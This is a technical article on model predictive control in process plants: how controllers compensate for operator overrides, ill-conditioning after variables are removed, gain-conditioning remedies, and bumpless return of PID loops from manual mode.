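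Reporting the freeze to the controller and stating the wanted result each cause problems when done alone. If the operator reports only the freeze, the controller compensates sooner, as the table shows, and the unwanted rise in tube temperature comes several minutes earlier. If the operator states only the result, the controller has a limit on $S$ but no signal that burner 1 is out of its control. It calculates that it can restore the stream without overheating the tube by raising burner 1 by 5, which would undo the operator's cut. The burner does not respond, the error remains, and the controller keeps raising its target for burner 1 until the target reaches its upper limit. Only then does it adjust burner 2. The temperatures end up where they should, but the stored target for burner 1 is now far from the actual flow, which matters when the operator hands the burner back.

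When nobody has a model for $S$, the operator can still get the cooling by preventing the controller from compensating. Lowering the target for the stream by 10 degrees along with the cut leaves the controller nothing to correct. Clamping burner 2 at its current value has the same effect while conditions are steady, but then neither burner can correct the stream when the feed changes. Both methods require the operator to work out the effect on $T$ in advance.

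### How a controller shares an error it cannot remove

In the furnace, burner 2 could move far enough to restore the stream completely. Often the remaining MVs can only reduce the error, and compensating for it can push a CV that was on target off it. Forbes and colleagues show this with a paper machine, which dries a moving sheet of paper with steam. The two MVs are the steam pressures in dryer sections 4 and 5. The two CVs are the sheet's moisture at the size press, which coats the paper partway through the machine, and at the reel, which winds up the finished paper.

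One study compares two ways of controlling a paper machine after a disturbance has pushed the moisture at both the size press and the reel off target. With two separate loops, dryer section 4 brings the size-press moisture back to its setpoint, but section 5 reaches its upper steam limit and the reel moisture stays off target. With an MPC, section 5 reaches the same limit, but the controller uses section 4 to adjust both moistures. It dries the sheet beyond the size-press setpoint so that the reel moisture ends up closer to its own setpoint.

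An MPC does this because it typically adds up squared errors, so one large error adds more to the total than two errors half its size. For example, suppose that the reel is 2 points too wet, the size press is on target, and more steam in section 4 lowers both moistures equally. If the steam stays the same, the total is $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$. Enough extra steam to dry the sheet by one more point makes the size press 1 point too dry and leaves the reel 1 point too wet, which lowers the total to $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. A controller that ranked the size press first, as DMC-plus can, would keep the size press on target and leave the reel wet.

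The steam limit in this example is physical, or at least does not come from an operator's intervention during the run, but the optimizer would treat an operator's limit the same way. If an operator lowered the steam limit in section 5 to protect a leaking joint, the controller would respond the same way in section 4, and the operator would see the size press go too dry for no visible reason. Forbes and colleagues expect many operators not to understand such an outcome, and say the controller may seem to have overreacted to someone used to single loops. Their comparison covers one disturbance on a process with two inputs and two outputs, so it shows the mechanism but not how often it surprises anyone in practice.

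Forbes and colleagues also warn that when an operator drops CVs or MVs from a large controller, the chance of unexpected MV movements is relatively high, because the controller re-optimizes with everything that remains. A fixed MV affects several CVs, each of which depends on other MVs, and moving those disturbs further CVs. The response may therefore appear in equipment the operator was not watching. They add that these movements may be correct, or they may be undesired consequences of an unusual way of running the unit.

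One remedy they discuss is to split the controller into several smaller ones with limited interactions. The operator then has fewer MVs to watch after dropping a variable, and the effects of an override are easier to predict, but no single controller optimizes the whole process. They also recommend displaying predicted values, which would have helped in the furnace. The display would have shown the planned rise of 10 units at burner 2 from the first minute, though not the tube's predicted temperature, because the controller had no model for it.

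### The case for compensation

The controller is arguably doing its job when it compensates this way, since it is meant to keep the product on target while part of the plant is unavailable. Qin and Badgwell's list of the general objectives of an MPC ends with controlling as much of the plant as possible when signals and actuators fail. If a technician has to clean burner 1 during the shift, the operator wants burner 2 to take over the load. If the fuel valve on burner 1 sticks, the operator also wants burner 2 to compensate, so that the stream doesn't cool by 10 degrees while the control room works out what happened. An MPC that stopped compensating whenever a person changed an MV by hand would be much less useful, and operators would probably have to switch to manual far more often.

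The objection holds whenever the operator cares about the fixed MV itself. It fails if the operator fixed the MV only to get some other result that isn't one of the controller's CVs, and restoring the CVs pushes that result the wrong way. The furnace's gains meet the second condition, which an engineer can check in advance for each pair of MVs. The first depends on why the operator acted. A controller that works around a fixed MV in this way is an example of a wider pattern, in which an optimizer barred from one option takes the nearest one still open.

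Another argument against compensation is that it can hide a failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about what automation leaves for people to do in process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) notes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by controlling against the changes in the variables, so that no trend becomes apparent until it is beyond control. Suppose burner 1 in the furnace clogs slowly and loses one unit of heat an hour. The controller adds two units an hour at burner 2 to keep the stream on target. If burner 2 has 20 units of room, the stream's temperature stays flat for ten hours, then starts to fall by 2 degrees an hour because burner 2 has reached its limit. During those ten hours, the tube gets 20 degrees hotter.

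Bainbridge concludes that the automatic system should also monitor unusual movement of the variables, and that it should fail obviously. This is in tension with the aim of controlling as much as possible for as long as possible. The controller can do both if it keeps compensating and raises an alarm about the MV it is using to compensate. The movement of burner 2 is a better signal for this alarm than the prediction error. An alarm on the error could catch a clogging burner, which produces a growing bias. But a known override produces almost no bias because the model accounts for the change, so the compensation shows only in the MVs.

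### The record of incidents

A brief search found no published investigation of a plant accident caused by a controller compensating for an operator's override. This is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because the search was narrow and many cases would end in off-specification product or an annoyed operator switching off the MPC, neither of which would lead to a public investigation.

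The closest case is a fire at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, on 19 November 2023. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2025) found that furnace tubes had reached 1,710 °F, against a design temperature of 1,120 °F. Control room staff asked a field operator to shut individual burners by hand to cool the tubes. Just after he closed the second burner, a tube ruptured, and he suffered third-degree burns over more than 80 percent of his body.

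The circumstances resemble the illustration, but the mechanism was different. The CSB attributes the overheating to an open valve that diverted much of the flow around the furnace and to cover plates that blocked the air supply of two burners, which led to fuel burning higher up among the tubes. It does not attribute the overheating to a controller raising the other burners, so the case is a better example of unknown changes than of compensation. Before the rupture, the operators had increased the diesel flow to carry heat away from the tubes, but the added diesel also went around the furnace, and a flow meter upstream of the diversion continued to show adequate flow. Like an MPC after an unreported override, the operators were relying on an outdated model of the plant, and each correction had less effect than they expected.

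## Ill-conditioning after a variable is removed

When an operator freezes an MV, the controller can compensate only if the remaining MVs can produce the same effects. Sometimes the frozen MV was the only one that could easily move two CVs in different directions, and the remaining system is ill-conditioned. Such a plant can be harder to run than one that has clearly run out of degrees of freedom, because a mathematical solution still exists and the controller will attempt it, however large the moves.

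### Strong and weak directions

Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, use a distillation column that has since become a standard example. Its overhead product is 99% light component and its bottoms product 1%. The controller adjusts the reflux $L$ and the boilup $V$, which is the vapour that the heat at the base sends up the column. Both compositions are fractions of the light component, so a purer overhead has a higher value and a purer bottoms product a lower one. The steady-state gains are

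$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta y_D\\ \Delta x_B\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.878&-0.864\\ 1.082&-1.096\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta L\\ \Delta V\end{pmatrix}$$

where $y_D$ is the overhead composition and $x_B$ the bottoms composition.

Raising the reflux by one unit and cutting the boilup by one changes the compositions by 1.742 and 2.178. Raising both by one unit changes them by 0.014 and −0.014. The two moves are equally large, but the first has about 140 times the effect. This dependence of the response on the combination of moves is called directionality.

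The first move changes how much of the feed leaves at the top rather than the bottom. In a high-purity column, the overhead flow has to match the amount of light component in the feed almost exactly, so a small imbalance spoils a product. The second move sends more vapour up and more liquid down while both product flows stay the same, which makes both products slightly purer.

Singular values put numbers on this. Measure the size of a set of changes by the square root of the sum of their squares. The largest singular value, $\bar\sigma$, is the biggest response that a combined move of size one can produce. The smallest, $\underline\sigma$, describes the hardest change to make, since a change of size one in the least responsive direction takes a move of size $1/\underline\sigma$. For this column the values are 1.972 and 0.0139, so the hardest change takes a move about 72 times its own size.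 The condition number is their ratio:

$$\gamma=\frac{\bar\sigma}{\underline\sigma}=\frac{1.972}{0.0139}\approx 141.7$$

Singular values and condition numbers depend on the units. In *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning*, O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi (2022) give the example of a column that separates butane from heavier hydrocarbons. For one pair of its MVs and one pair of its CVs, the condition number fell from 11.7 in engineering units to 2.7 after they scaled each gain by the typical size of the MV's moves and by the largest gain for that CV. The textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* has an extreme case, in which two MVs each affect only their own CV, with gains of 100 and 1. The condition number is 100, but a change of units reduces it to 1. By contrast, even the most favourable scaling only reduces the high-purity column's condition number from 141.7 to 138.3.

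The relative gain, which appeared briefly in the furnace example, does not depend on scaling. For two MVs and two CVs it is

$$\lambda_{11}=\frac{\text{gain of MV 1 on CV 1 with MV 2 fixed}}{\text{gain of MV 1 on CV 1 with CV 2 held}}=\frac{1}{1-\dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gain of MV $j$ on CV $i$. Changing the units of any variable multiplies the top and bottom of the inner fraction equally. For the column, $\lambda_{11}$ is 35.1. Once something holds the bottoms composition constant, reflux keeps only a thirty-fifth of its effect on the overhead, 0.025 instead of 0.878.

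The textbook treats relative gains above about 5 to 10, at the speeds that matter for control, as a sign that a plant is fundamentally hard to control. A relative change of $-1/\lambda_{11}$ in the gain $g_{11}$ makes the matrix singular, so no combination of moves can control the two CVs separately. Here that is a decrease of 2.8%, from 0.878 to about 0.853, and few plant tests can measure a gain that accurately.

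### Freezing the variable that kept two results apart

Suppose this column had a third MV that raised the overhead composition by 0.5 per unit and lowered the bottoms composition by 0.5. The plant would then have three MVs and two CVs, and its condition number would be about 2.8, low enough that the full gain matrix would not worry an engineer.

Suppose a disturbance requires the controller to raise the overhead composition by 0.01 and lower the bottoms composition by 0.01. The third MV can do this alone with a move of 0.02. If an operator has frozen it, the remaining system has a condition number of 142, and the controller has to raise both reflux and boilup by 0.71. Their effects mostly cancel, and the small difference is the required correction.

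That works only if the two flows arrive as ordered. If the reflux move lands 10% high and the boilup move 10% low, the compositions change by about +0.13 and +0.15. Both errors are more than ten times the correction that the controller was trying to make, and the bottoms composition has gone the wrong way. The same 10% error in the third MV would have missed by 0.001. (A real composition cannot rise from 0.99 by 0.13. The model is linear, so the proportions matter here and the absolute sizes do not.)

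The error is easy to remove once the controller measures it, because it lies in the strong direction. About 0.07 less reflux and 0.07 more boilup would nearly cancel it. But compositions respond slowly (the model's time constant is 75 minutes), and the next disturbance in the weak direction causes a new excursion.

Skogestad and colleagues simulated this sensitivity with a controller that inverts the gain matrix and therefore makes large moves in the weak direction. They raised the overhead composition setpoint by 1 unit and left the bottoms setpoint unchanged. With exact flows, the compositions reached their setpoints quickly. With reflux moves 20% too large and boilup moves 20% too small, both compositions reached about 6 before settling at 1 and 0. They consider a 20% error in a flow change reasonable for process control, although flow measurement in the base layer can reduce it.

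A high condition number does not always cause this trouble. When Skogestad and colleagues replaced reflux with the overhead product flow as an MV, the column's condition number was still 70.8, yet the same 20% errors hardly affected the result. The product flow acts almost entirely in the strong direction and the boilup in the weak one, so an error in the large boilup move no longer affects the product split. The damage after a freeze therefore depends on which loops are left in service as well as on the condition number. Skogestad and colleagues describe their model as very simple, and it assumes that the liquid level at the top responds perfectly.

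### Which removals can do this

Freezing an MV can raise the condition number only if the plant is fat, with more MVs than CVs. The spare MVs give the controller several ways to make each change, and losing an MV removes some of them. In a square or thin plant, losing an MV leaves the controller unable to hold every CV independently, but it cannot raise the condition number. Dropping a CV can raise the condition number only if the plant is thin, because in a fat or square plant it only removes a requirement.

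Losing a CV can also make the control problem ill-conditioned. *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control* (Harb, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a fluid catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Two of its MPC's 8 MVs are the flows of light and heavy gas oil drawn from the fractionating column. They affect four of the 13 CVs in almost the same proportions, and the light draw also affects a fifth. If the fifth CV drops out, perhaps because its sensor has failed, the two draws become nearly interchangeable. The model still contains a small difference between them, most of which may be error from the plant test. The controller can treat that difference as an extra degree of freedom, raising one draw while cutting the other to get an effect that exists mainly in the model.

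Harb and colleagues state that removing MVs does not make a well-conditioned gain matrix ill-conditioned. This is true of their full matrix, which is thin, but the column with three MVs is a counterexample to the general claim. The full matrix is also seldom the relevant one. If only three of the 13 CVs are at a limit and all 8 MVs are free, the plant is temporarily fat, and freezing an MV can make it ill-conditioned.

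Changing a limit can have a similar effect without removing any variable, because limits determine which CVs are active together. In slides on their method, O'Connor and colleagues show a steady-state optimizer with two MVs and two CVs. When the CVs were well separated, lowering one CV's high limit from 1.1 to 1.0 shifted the planned MV changes from −0.25 and +5.2 to +0.1 and +4.9. In an ill-conditioned version, lowering the limit from 1.2 to 1.0 shifted them from −10 and +10 to +10 and +0.05. An operator who made that small change would see one MV's planned change swing by 20 units, with no obvious connection to the edit.

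Plants often contain near-duplicate CVs by design. The butane column has both an analyser and a pressure-corrected temperature for the heavy material in the overhead, because the analyser may not be reliable. The duplication does no visible harm when the limits are wide. According to O'Connor and colleagues, problems start when the analyser drifts and the controller tries to hold one reading at a high limit and the other at a low limit. The optimizer then tries to satisfy both by using the tiny modelled difference between them, and drives the unit in unreasonable directions without reducing the errors. Engineers who see this may conclude that the model is bad and repeat the plant test, which is unlikely to help.

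### What each remedy gives up

The controller cannot remove the plant's weakness, so every remedy gives up some control or speed. Three remedies work while the plant is running. The table applies them to the illustration above, where the third MV is frozen and the controller needs to change the overhead by +0.01 and the bottoms by −0.01.

| Response | Reflux move | Boilup move | Overhead change | Bottoms change |
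|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct both, flows exact | +0.714 | +0.714 | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| Correct both, flows 10% off | +0.786 | +0.643 | +0.134 | +0.146 |
| Drop the bottoms composition | +0.011 | 0 | +0.010 | +0.012 |
| Singular value thresholding | −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Move suppression, first cycle | +0.013 | +0.014 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Dropping the lower-ranked CV is the most transparent remedy. The controller corrects the overhead with a small, safe move, but the bottoms composition gets worse. Pannocchia and Rawlings (2001), in *Robustness of MPC and Disturbance Models for Multivariable Ill-conditioned Processes*, describe a commercial product, SMC-IDCOM, that does this automatically. Users rank the CVs, and when SMC-IDCOM detects a high condition number, it drops low-ranked CVs until the rest are well-conditioned.

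Qin and Badgwell describe a test of an earlier version by Grosdidier, Froisy and Hammann in 1988. The test simulated the regenerator of a catalytic cracker, where air burns coke off the catalyst. The controller adjusted three MVs (feed oil, recycled oil and air) to control the flue gas composition, the flue gas temperature and the catalyst bed temperature. When the oxygen analyser failed, only the two temperatures were left to control, and they respond to the MVs in very similar ways. A supervisor routine, which screens each sub-plant before the controller uses it, classified the pair as ill-conditioned and kept only the flue gas temperature, following a preset priority. With the supervisor switched off, the same failure led to erratic and unacceptable moves.

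The two temperatures must have been just as hard to control independently before the failure. Presumably the controller was holding oxygen and only one of the temperatures until the failure led it to control the other as well. If so, the danger came from using the spare MV to control the second temperature, and an operator who drops a CV by hand could set off the same sequence.

Singular value thresholding, which Honeywell's RMPCT uses, discards every singular value below a threshold and rebuilds the gain matrix from the rest. Only the column's strong direction remains, so the controller treats the two compositions as one variable, roughly their weighted average. A request to raise one and lower the other leaves that average almost unchanged, so the controller barely moves. Qin and Badgwell point out that if one controlled variable has a much heavier weight than the other, the combined variable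 becomes nearly that variable alone. The threshold is also hard to choose. O'Connor and colleagues explain that a low threshold can miss gains that need fixing, while a high one can discard a small degree of freedom that the unit really has.

DMC-plus relies on move suppression, a penalty on move size. The table assumes that the controller minimizes the squared composition errors plus 0.01 times the squared moves. In the strong direction the penalty has almost no effect, and the controller closes 99.7% of a gap in one cycle. In the weak direction it closes about 2% per cycle, so it needs about 36 cycles to remove half of the error, even if the compositions respond instantly. The flows still eventually approach the same large values, but feedback can correct the errors in each small step along the way. The penalty slows the approach but does not change the resting point chosen by the steady-state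 optimizer, and that point may still jump when a limit changes.

Better feedback can help without giving up control of either composition. Pannocchia and Rawlings ran an MPC on the same column, with some added dynamics and a delay, and allowed errors of up to 20% in each flow. With the usual bias correction, the controller performed poorly when the two errors had opposite signs, and it responded sluggishly to a setpoint change in the weak direction. With a model of input disturbances instead, it performed well across the range of flow errors, presumably because a flow that is 20% too high is an input error. However, the best disturbance model depends on which disturbance occurs. The simulations also left out constraints. With an operator's limits in force, the controller might not be able to make the large moves that the weak direction requires.

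### Adjusting the model in advance

Engineers can also change the gain matrix before the controller goes into service, so that no sub-plant causes large moves. They either make two nearly proportional sets of gains exactly proportional, which removes the false degree of freedom, or make them less nearly proportional, which reduces the size of the moves. Doing this by hand is laborious because each gain belongs to many sub-plants. In one example from O'Connor and colleagues' slides, raising a single gain from 6.1 to 6.6 reduced one relative gain from 61 to 11 but increased the magnitude of another from 6.8 to 16.5. Deleting a small gain is also risky. The slides describe a case at Mitsubishi in which deleting a gain that engineers had thought insignificant made the controller unstable.

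The number of possible sub-plants makes it hard to check and repair them all. A controller with 10 MVs and 19 CVs has $2^{29}$, or about 537 million, because each variable may be in or out of the problem at any time. Qin and Badgwell consider it nearly impossible to check every sub-plant during design and recommend checking the condition number of the current one at every cycle. A computer that took a tenth of a millisecond for each could check all 537 million in about 15 hours, so for a controller of this size the harder part is repairing them all with one set of gains. For the olefins controller mentioned earlier, even checking them all is infeasible, since the number of sub-plants has 267 digits. Most of these combinations would never occur, but nobody has a list of those that will.

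The binning method of O’Connor and colleagues avoids the search for sub-plants with two MVs and two CVs. The engineer first scales the gains so that they lie between −1 and 1, then chooses the largest acceptable relative gain, for which 12 is a reasonable value in practice. This defines a series of permitted values, each a fixed fraction of the one before:

$$B_i=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^i=1,\;0.917,\;0.840,\;0.770,\;\dots$$

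Rounding each gain to the nearest permitted value, with its sign unchanged, makes the size of the inner fraction in the relative gain formula a whole-number power of 0.917. If the fraction is exactly 1, the two CVs are exactly collinear, meaning they respond in the same proportions to both MVs, so the optimizer has no false difference to use. Otherwise, the relative gain is at most 12 in size. One pass over the matrix is enough, and no gain changes by more than about 4.35%. In the controller with 10 MVs and 19 CVs, this covers all 7,695 combinations of two MVs and two CVs, including any that remain after the operator removes variables.

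For the high-purity column, with equal typical moves for every MV, binning changes the reflux and boilup gains by less than 2%, which makes the two compositions exactly collinear for these MVs. The third MV stays clearly separate. The controller can therefore hold both compositions while all three MVs are available, but it treats the compositions as a single variable once the operator freezes the third MV. If the composition limits then conflict, the optimizer gives up the less important one. This is probably the best an operator could hope for with this column, though the controller no longer uses the weak but real ability of reflux and boilup to purify both products.

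The guarantee covers only two-by-two sub-plants, so larger ones can still be ill-conditioned. In the butane column, which has 5 MVs and 8 CVs, binning reduced the number of three-by-three sub-plants with condition numbers above 100 from 34 to 2, and of four-by-four ones from 36 to 1. Extending the method is difficult because calculating the relative gain of a larger matrix requires the matrix's inverse, which does not exist when some of its variables are exactly collinear. Binning can also put a gain in the wrong bin, and so create a degree of freedom that the plant lacks or remove one that it has. O'Connor and colleagues therefore treat binning as a first step, before engineers simulate the optimizer's solutions and compare them with what they know of the process. Another open problem listed in their slides is that some gains must keep fixed ratios or sums to respect the plant's mass balance.

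Harb and colleagues consider larger sub-plants directly. They extend a method that Sanborn describes in *Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*. The method ranks the MVs by influence and flags any whose effect is almost entirely a combination of the effects of higher-ranked ones, usually when less than 5% of its influence is independent. The extended version repeats the test for every way of removing up to a chosen number of CVs, and adjusts the gains of the flagged MVs. For the catalytic cracker they chose a limit of six CVs, assuming operators would switch the MPC off if it lost more, which gave 4,095 combinations.

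The full matrix needed no repair, but removing a single CV caused a problem in 4 of 13 cases. The procedure changed 20 of the 43 nonzero gains, by 5% on average and by 22% at most. It never reverses the sign of a gain or shrinks one by more than 5%, and engineers can lock gains that they trust. In one case, a repair without the sign rule would have changed a gain from 0.51 to −0.10. For some combinations, no adjustment satisfies all of these restrictions, and the procedure leaves the problem in place.

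The search covered a stated list of CV losses, with known gaps, and used only one controller's steady-state gains. It did not include cases where an operator freezes MVs while only a few CVs are active, and Harb and colleagues leave dynamic simulations of the controller to future work.

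## Switching one loop to manual and back beneath the optimizer

The optimizer's problem changes when it loses an MV and again when it gets the MV back. The return can be harder to handle because the controllers above the valve may keep calculating while the loop is out of service. Unless engineers prevent it, these controllers accumulate corrections that cannot reach the plant during that time, then apply them when the loop returns.

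### Three modes of a loop

Åström and Hägglund's textbook chapter *PID Control* notes that practically all controllers have a manual and an automatic mode, and that controllers connected to others have more modes. Beneath an MPC, the important one is cascade mode, in which the setpoint comes from another controller.

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | What moves the valve | What the MPC can do with this MV |
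|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | None in use | The operator | Measure it |
| Automatic | The operator | The loop | Measure it |
| Cascade | The MPC or another controller | The loop | Adjust it |

The MPC can treat a loop that has left cascade as a disturbance variable only if it receives the loop's status signal and measured flow or temperature, which may differ from the last setpoint the MPC sent.

Putting a loop in manual also changes the plant that the MPC's model describes. Qin and Badgwell report that nobody may change the configuration or tuning of the PID loops during a plant test, and that a significant change in tuning later may require a new model. The model therefore describes a plant whose loops are working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an MPC adjusts a column's feed rate and the setpoint of a tray-temperature loop. While the loop holds the temperature, one more unit of feed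 adds 0.1 to the impurity of the bottoms product. With the loop in manual, the same unit of feed also cools the tray by 0.5 degrees, and each degree of cooling adds another 0.2 to the impurity, so the feed has twice its modelled effect. An MPC that reads the tray temperature as a DV can correct for the cooling only after it has happened.

### How a loop winds up

Most base-layer loops use the proportional and integral parts of PID control, without the derivative part. The output $u$ of such a PI controller is

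$$u = K e + I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{K}{T_i}\,e$$

where $e$ is the setpoint minus the measurement, $K$ the gain, $T_i$ the integral time and $I$ the integral term. The integral term keeps changing until the error is zero. This removes steady errors when the output reaches the valve and causes windup when it does not.

Take a tray-temperature loop with a gain of 2 and an integral time of 10 minutes, again as an illustration. The temperature is at its setpoint of 120 °C with the steam valve 50% open, so $I$ is 50. An operator puts the loop in manual, and soon afterwards a colder feed lowers the temperature to 117 °C, where it stays for 30 minutes. If the controller keeps integrating, $I$ grows by

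$$\frac{K}{T_i}\,e\,t=\frac{2}{10}\times 3\times 30 = 18$$

When the operator switches back to automatic, the valve jumps from 50% to 74%. Windup accounts for 18 of the 24 points, and the proportional term for the other 6.

The tray also overshoots after the jump. Suppose each point of valve opening warms the tray by 0.3 degrees, so the right opening for the colder feed is 60%. The integral term then has to fall from 68 to 60, and it falls only while the temperature is above the setpoint. For it to fall by 8 points, the tray must accumulate $8 \times 10/2 = 40$ more degree-minutes above its setpoint than below it.

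A fully open valve has the same effect on the integral term as manual mode, because in both cases the controller's output stops influencing the plant. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con “tracking mode”*, therefore treats saturation and mode changes as one problem with different causes. Engineers call the remedy anti-windup for saturation and bumpless transfer for mode changes. Kothare and colleagues, in *A Unified Framework for the Study of Anti-Windup Designs* (1993), show that all the linear schemes known at the time for either purpose are special cases of one method, and that the method also covers controllers with several inputs and outputs.

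### Matching the loop's memory to the valve

The usual cure is back-calculation, which adds a second term to the integral:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{K}{T_i}\,e+\frac{1}{T_t}\,(u_{\text{actual}}-u)$$

Here $u$ is the calculated output, $u_{\text{actual}}$ is what the valve receives, and $T_t$ is the tracking time. In normal operation the two outputs are equal and the new term is zero. In manual, the term pulls the calculated output towards the valve's position.

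Tracking leaves a gap of $K e\,T_t/T_i$ between the calculated output and the valve, because the integral term settles when its error and tracking parts cancel. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, report a common rule of thumb that sets $T_t$ equal to $T_i$ for a PI controller. In the example, this would hold $I$ at 50, so returning the loop to automatic would still move the valve by 6 points. With a tracking time of one minute, the valve would move by 0.6 points.

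The conditioning technique, which Hanus and others developed, gives the same rule. Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996), in *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*, describe it through the "realizable reference", the setpoint that would have made the controller produce the output the plant received. The controller updates its memory as if that had been the setpoint. For a PI controller, this reduces to back-calculation with $T_t=T_i$. They recommend the technique for usual applications, except where the input limits are too restrictive.

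Caparroz and colleagues simulated PI loops with saturating actuators and found no single best method. With a short delay and an aggressive controller, resetting the integral at once after a setpoint change gave a total error up to 65% higher than the rule of thumb did. After load disturbances, the best tracking time was generally shorter than the integral time. These results are for saturation, where the controller's output still affects the plant whenever it comes back within limits. In manual, the controller has no influence until the loop returns to automatic, so a short tracking time should do little harm.

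Many products make the match exact. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an instruction that, throughout manual mode, calculates the integral term needed to reproduce the manual output. In the example, the instruction would set $I$ to 44, since $44+6=50$. For a controller without integral action, it adjusts a constant offset instead.

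The controller can also calculate only changes and add them to its last output. *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller*, by Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues, includes code in this incremental form. The controller's state is its stored output, so when it returns to automatic it starts from the manual value without checking for a mode change.

These methods depend on the value the controller takes as the valve's actual position. If a technician moves the valve to 35% with a handwheel while the controller tracks its own output of 50%, the valve will jump 15 points when the technician releases it. Hanus and Bogaerts (2001) point out that conditioning needs no advance knowledge of what alters the output, provided the actual value is measured. A valve that people can move by hand therefore needs a position sensor. Rockwell's instruction accepts a similar signal, called a tieback, when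 a separate manual station drives the valve.

Even after a bumpless return to automatic, the valve will move if there is an error. In the example, integral action would start opening it at 0.6 points a minute. Setting the setpoint to the measured 117 °C just before the switch removes the error, so the valve stays still. Someone must then decide how to bring the temperature back to 120 °C.

| Method | Integral term at return | Valve just after return | Net error still to come |
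|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 68 | 74% | 40 degree-minutes too hot |
| Back-calculation, $T_t=10$ min | 50 | 56% | 50 degree-minutes too cold |
| Exact back-calculation | 44 | 50% | 80 degree-minutes too cold |
| Exact back-calculation, setpoint moved to 117 °C | 50 | 50% | None against 117 °C |

The smoothest returns to automatic correct the temperature most slowly. An operator who needs a quick recovery can open the valve to about 60% in manual, let the tray warm to its target temperature, and then switch to automatic. Every method except an unprotected integral then gives almost the same result.

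### The optimizer above the loop

The MPC has its own memory, including the last targets it sent, a record of past moves and the bias on its predictions. Each can be wrong when a loop returns from manual.

In the furnace illustration, the MPC's stored target for burner 1 climbed to its upper limit, say +20, while the burner stayed at −5. If the MPC adds its next move to the stored target, the burner goes from −5 to about +20 as soon as the operator returns it to cascade. A limit on the size of each move does not help if the software measures the move from the stored target. The MPC has to replace its stored target with the measured fuel flow every cycle while the loop is out of cascade, so that its next move starts from the measured value.

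The status can also stay wrong after the loop returns from manual. If the signal still shows the loop as unavailable, the MPC treats the burner as a DV while the loop waits for the MPC to send setpoints. The burner stays at its last setpoint, and the optimizer has one fewer degree of freedom than the operator expects. This error is less dangerous than the opposite one, but it may last longer because the setpoint doesn't move.

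When a valve saturates, the MPC can enforce the one-way restriction on its MV with a temporary hard limit, as Qin and Badgwell describe. If the tray's setpoint is 120 °C but the tray reaches only 117 °C with the steam valve fully open, a limit at 120 °C leaves a dead band of 3 degrees. The MPC could lower the setpoint to 118 °C and predict a cooler tray, but the change would not last because the loop would soon open the valve fully again. Setting the limit at the measured 117 °C avoids this. Engineers also have to get the limit's direction right, since a fully open cooling-water valve means that the temperature setpoint cannot usefully go down. Between two PID loops, the code from Sundström and colleagues can do the equivalent job by accepting an external signal that blocks integration upwards, downwards or in both directions.

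Predictions can go stale as well. Qin and Badgwell give the form that the DMC family of controllers uses, for one MV and one CV:

$$y_{k+j}=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}s_i\,\Delta u_{k+j-i}+s_N\,u_{k+j-N}$$

The coefficient $s_i$ is the response $i$ cycles after a unit step in the MV, and $N$ is the number of cycles the plant takes to settle. Every prediction therefore includes the remaining effects of moves from the last $N$ cycles. If the record contains moves that the plant never made, the model predicts effects that will not occur.

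Suppose the furnace MPC recorded a planned fuel increase of 5 units at burner 1 while the burner was in manual and the fuel flow did not change. According to the model, the stream temperature will eventually rise 10 degrees, and half of that rise should have appeared by the time the loop returns. The temperature has not moved, so the bias is −5. The MPC therefore predicts a further rise of 5 degrees and cuts fuel to prevent it. The false prediction fades only when the recorded response is complete and the bias has absorbed all of it. Recording the measured fuel flow instead of the planned one prevents the error. Otherwise, the safest remedy is to keep the MV out of the MPC until the false moves are more than $N$ cycles old.

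Finally, even an MPC with a correct record may move the unit a long way, because the resting point changes as soon as burner 1 is free again. If engineers chose the original fuel flows as the preferred resting values, the MPC plans moves of +5 at burner 1 and −10 at burner 2. These moves are in the right direction, but the operator who returned one burner sees two moving, and any model error in either gain disturbs the stream.

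The type of optimizer affects the size of the jump. Qin and Badgwell explain that a linear program puts the resting point at a corner of the limits, so it can jump from one corner to another when the limits change. A quadratic program is less prone to this. Engineers often penalize movement of the resting point, but this slows the rejection of disturbances.

A tight limit on how fast an MV may move can also cause DMC-plus to switch itself off, which it does if its planned moves end far from the resting point. With a limit of 0.1 units per move and a plan of 30 moves, burner 1 could move only 3 of the 5 units it needed to, and the controller might shut down while the operator was restoring normal operation. Clamping the returned MV near its current value is safer, because the optimizer then chooses a resting point that the plan can reach.

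### An order for returning one loop

The mechanisms above suggest working upwards from the valve, with one loop at a time:

1. Check that the reason for manual mode is gone, that the measurement is good and that the valve responds to small changes.
2. Compare the controller's output with the valve's real position and correct any difference.
3. Set the setpoint equal to the measurement.
4. Switch the loop to automatic and watch it hold its setpoint through a small disturbance or a small setpoint change.
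5. In the MPC, with the MV still out of service, check that its current value matches the loop's setpoint and that its recent history comes from measurements. If the history is wrong, wait for the plant's settling time.
6. Narrow the MV's limits around its current value.
7. Switch the loop to cascade and confirm that the MPC's status for it changes.
8. Enable the MV in the MPC and look at the planned resting values of all the MVs, since others may move too.
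9. Widen the limits in steps until they are back at their normal values.

The order matters most at steps 3 to 7. If an operator switches to cascade first, this exposes the valve to whatever setpoint the upper layer last stored. Step 4 also separates loop faults from MPC faults. If the loop oscillates in automatic, the cause is in the loop.

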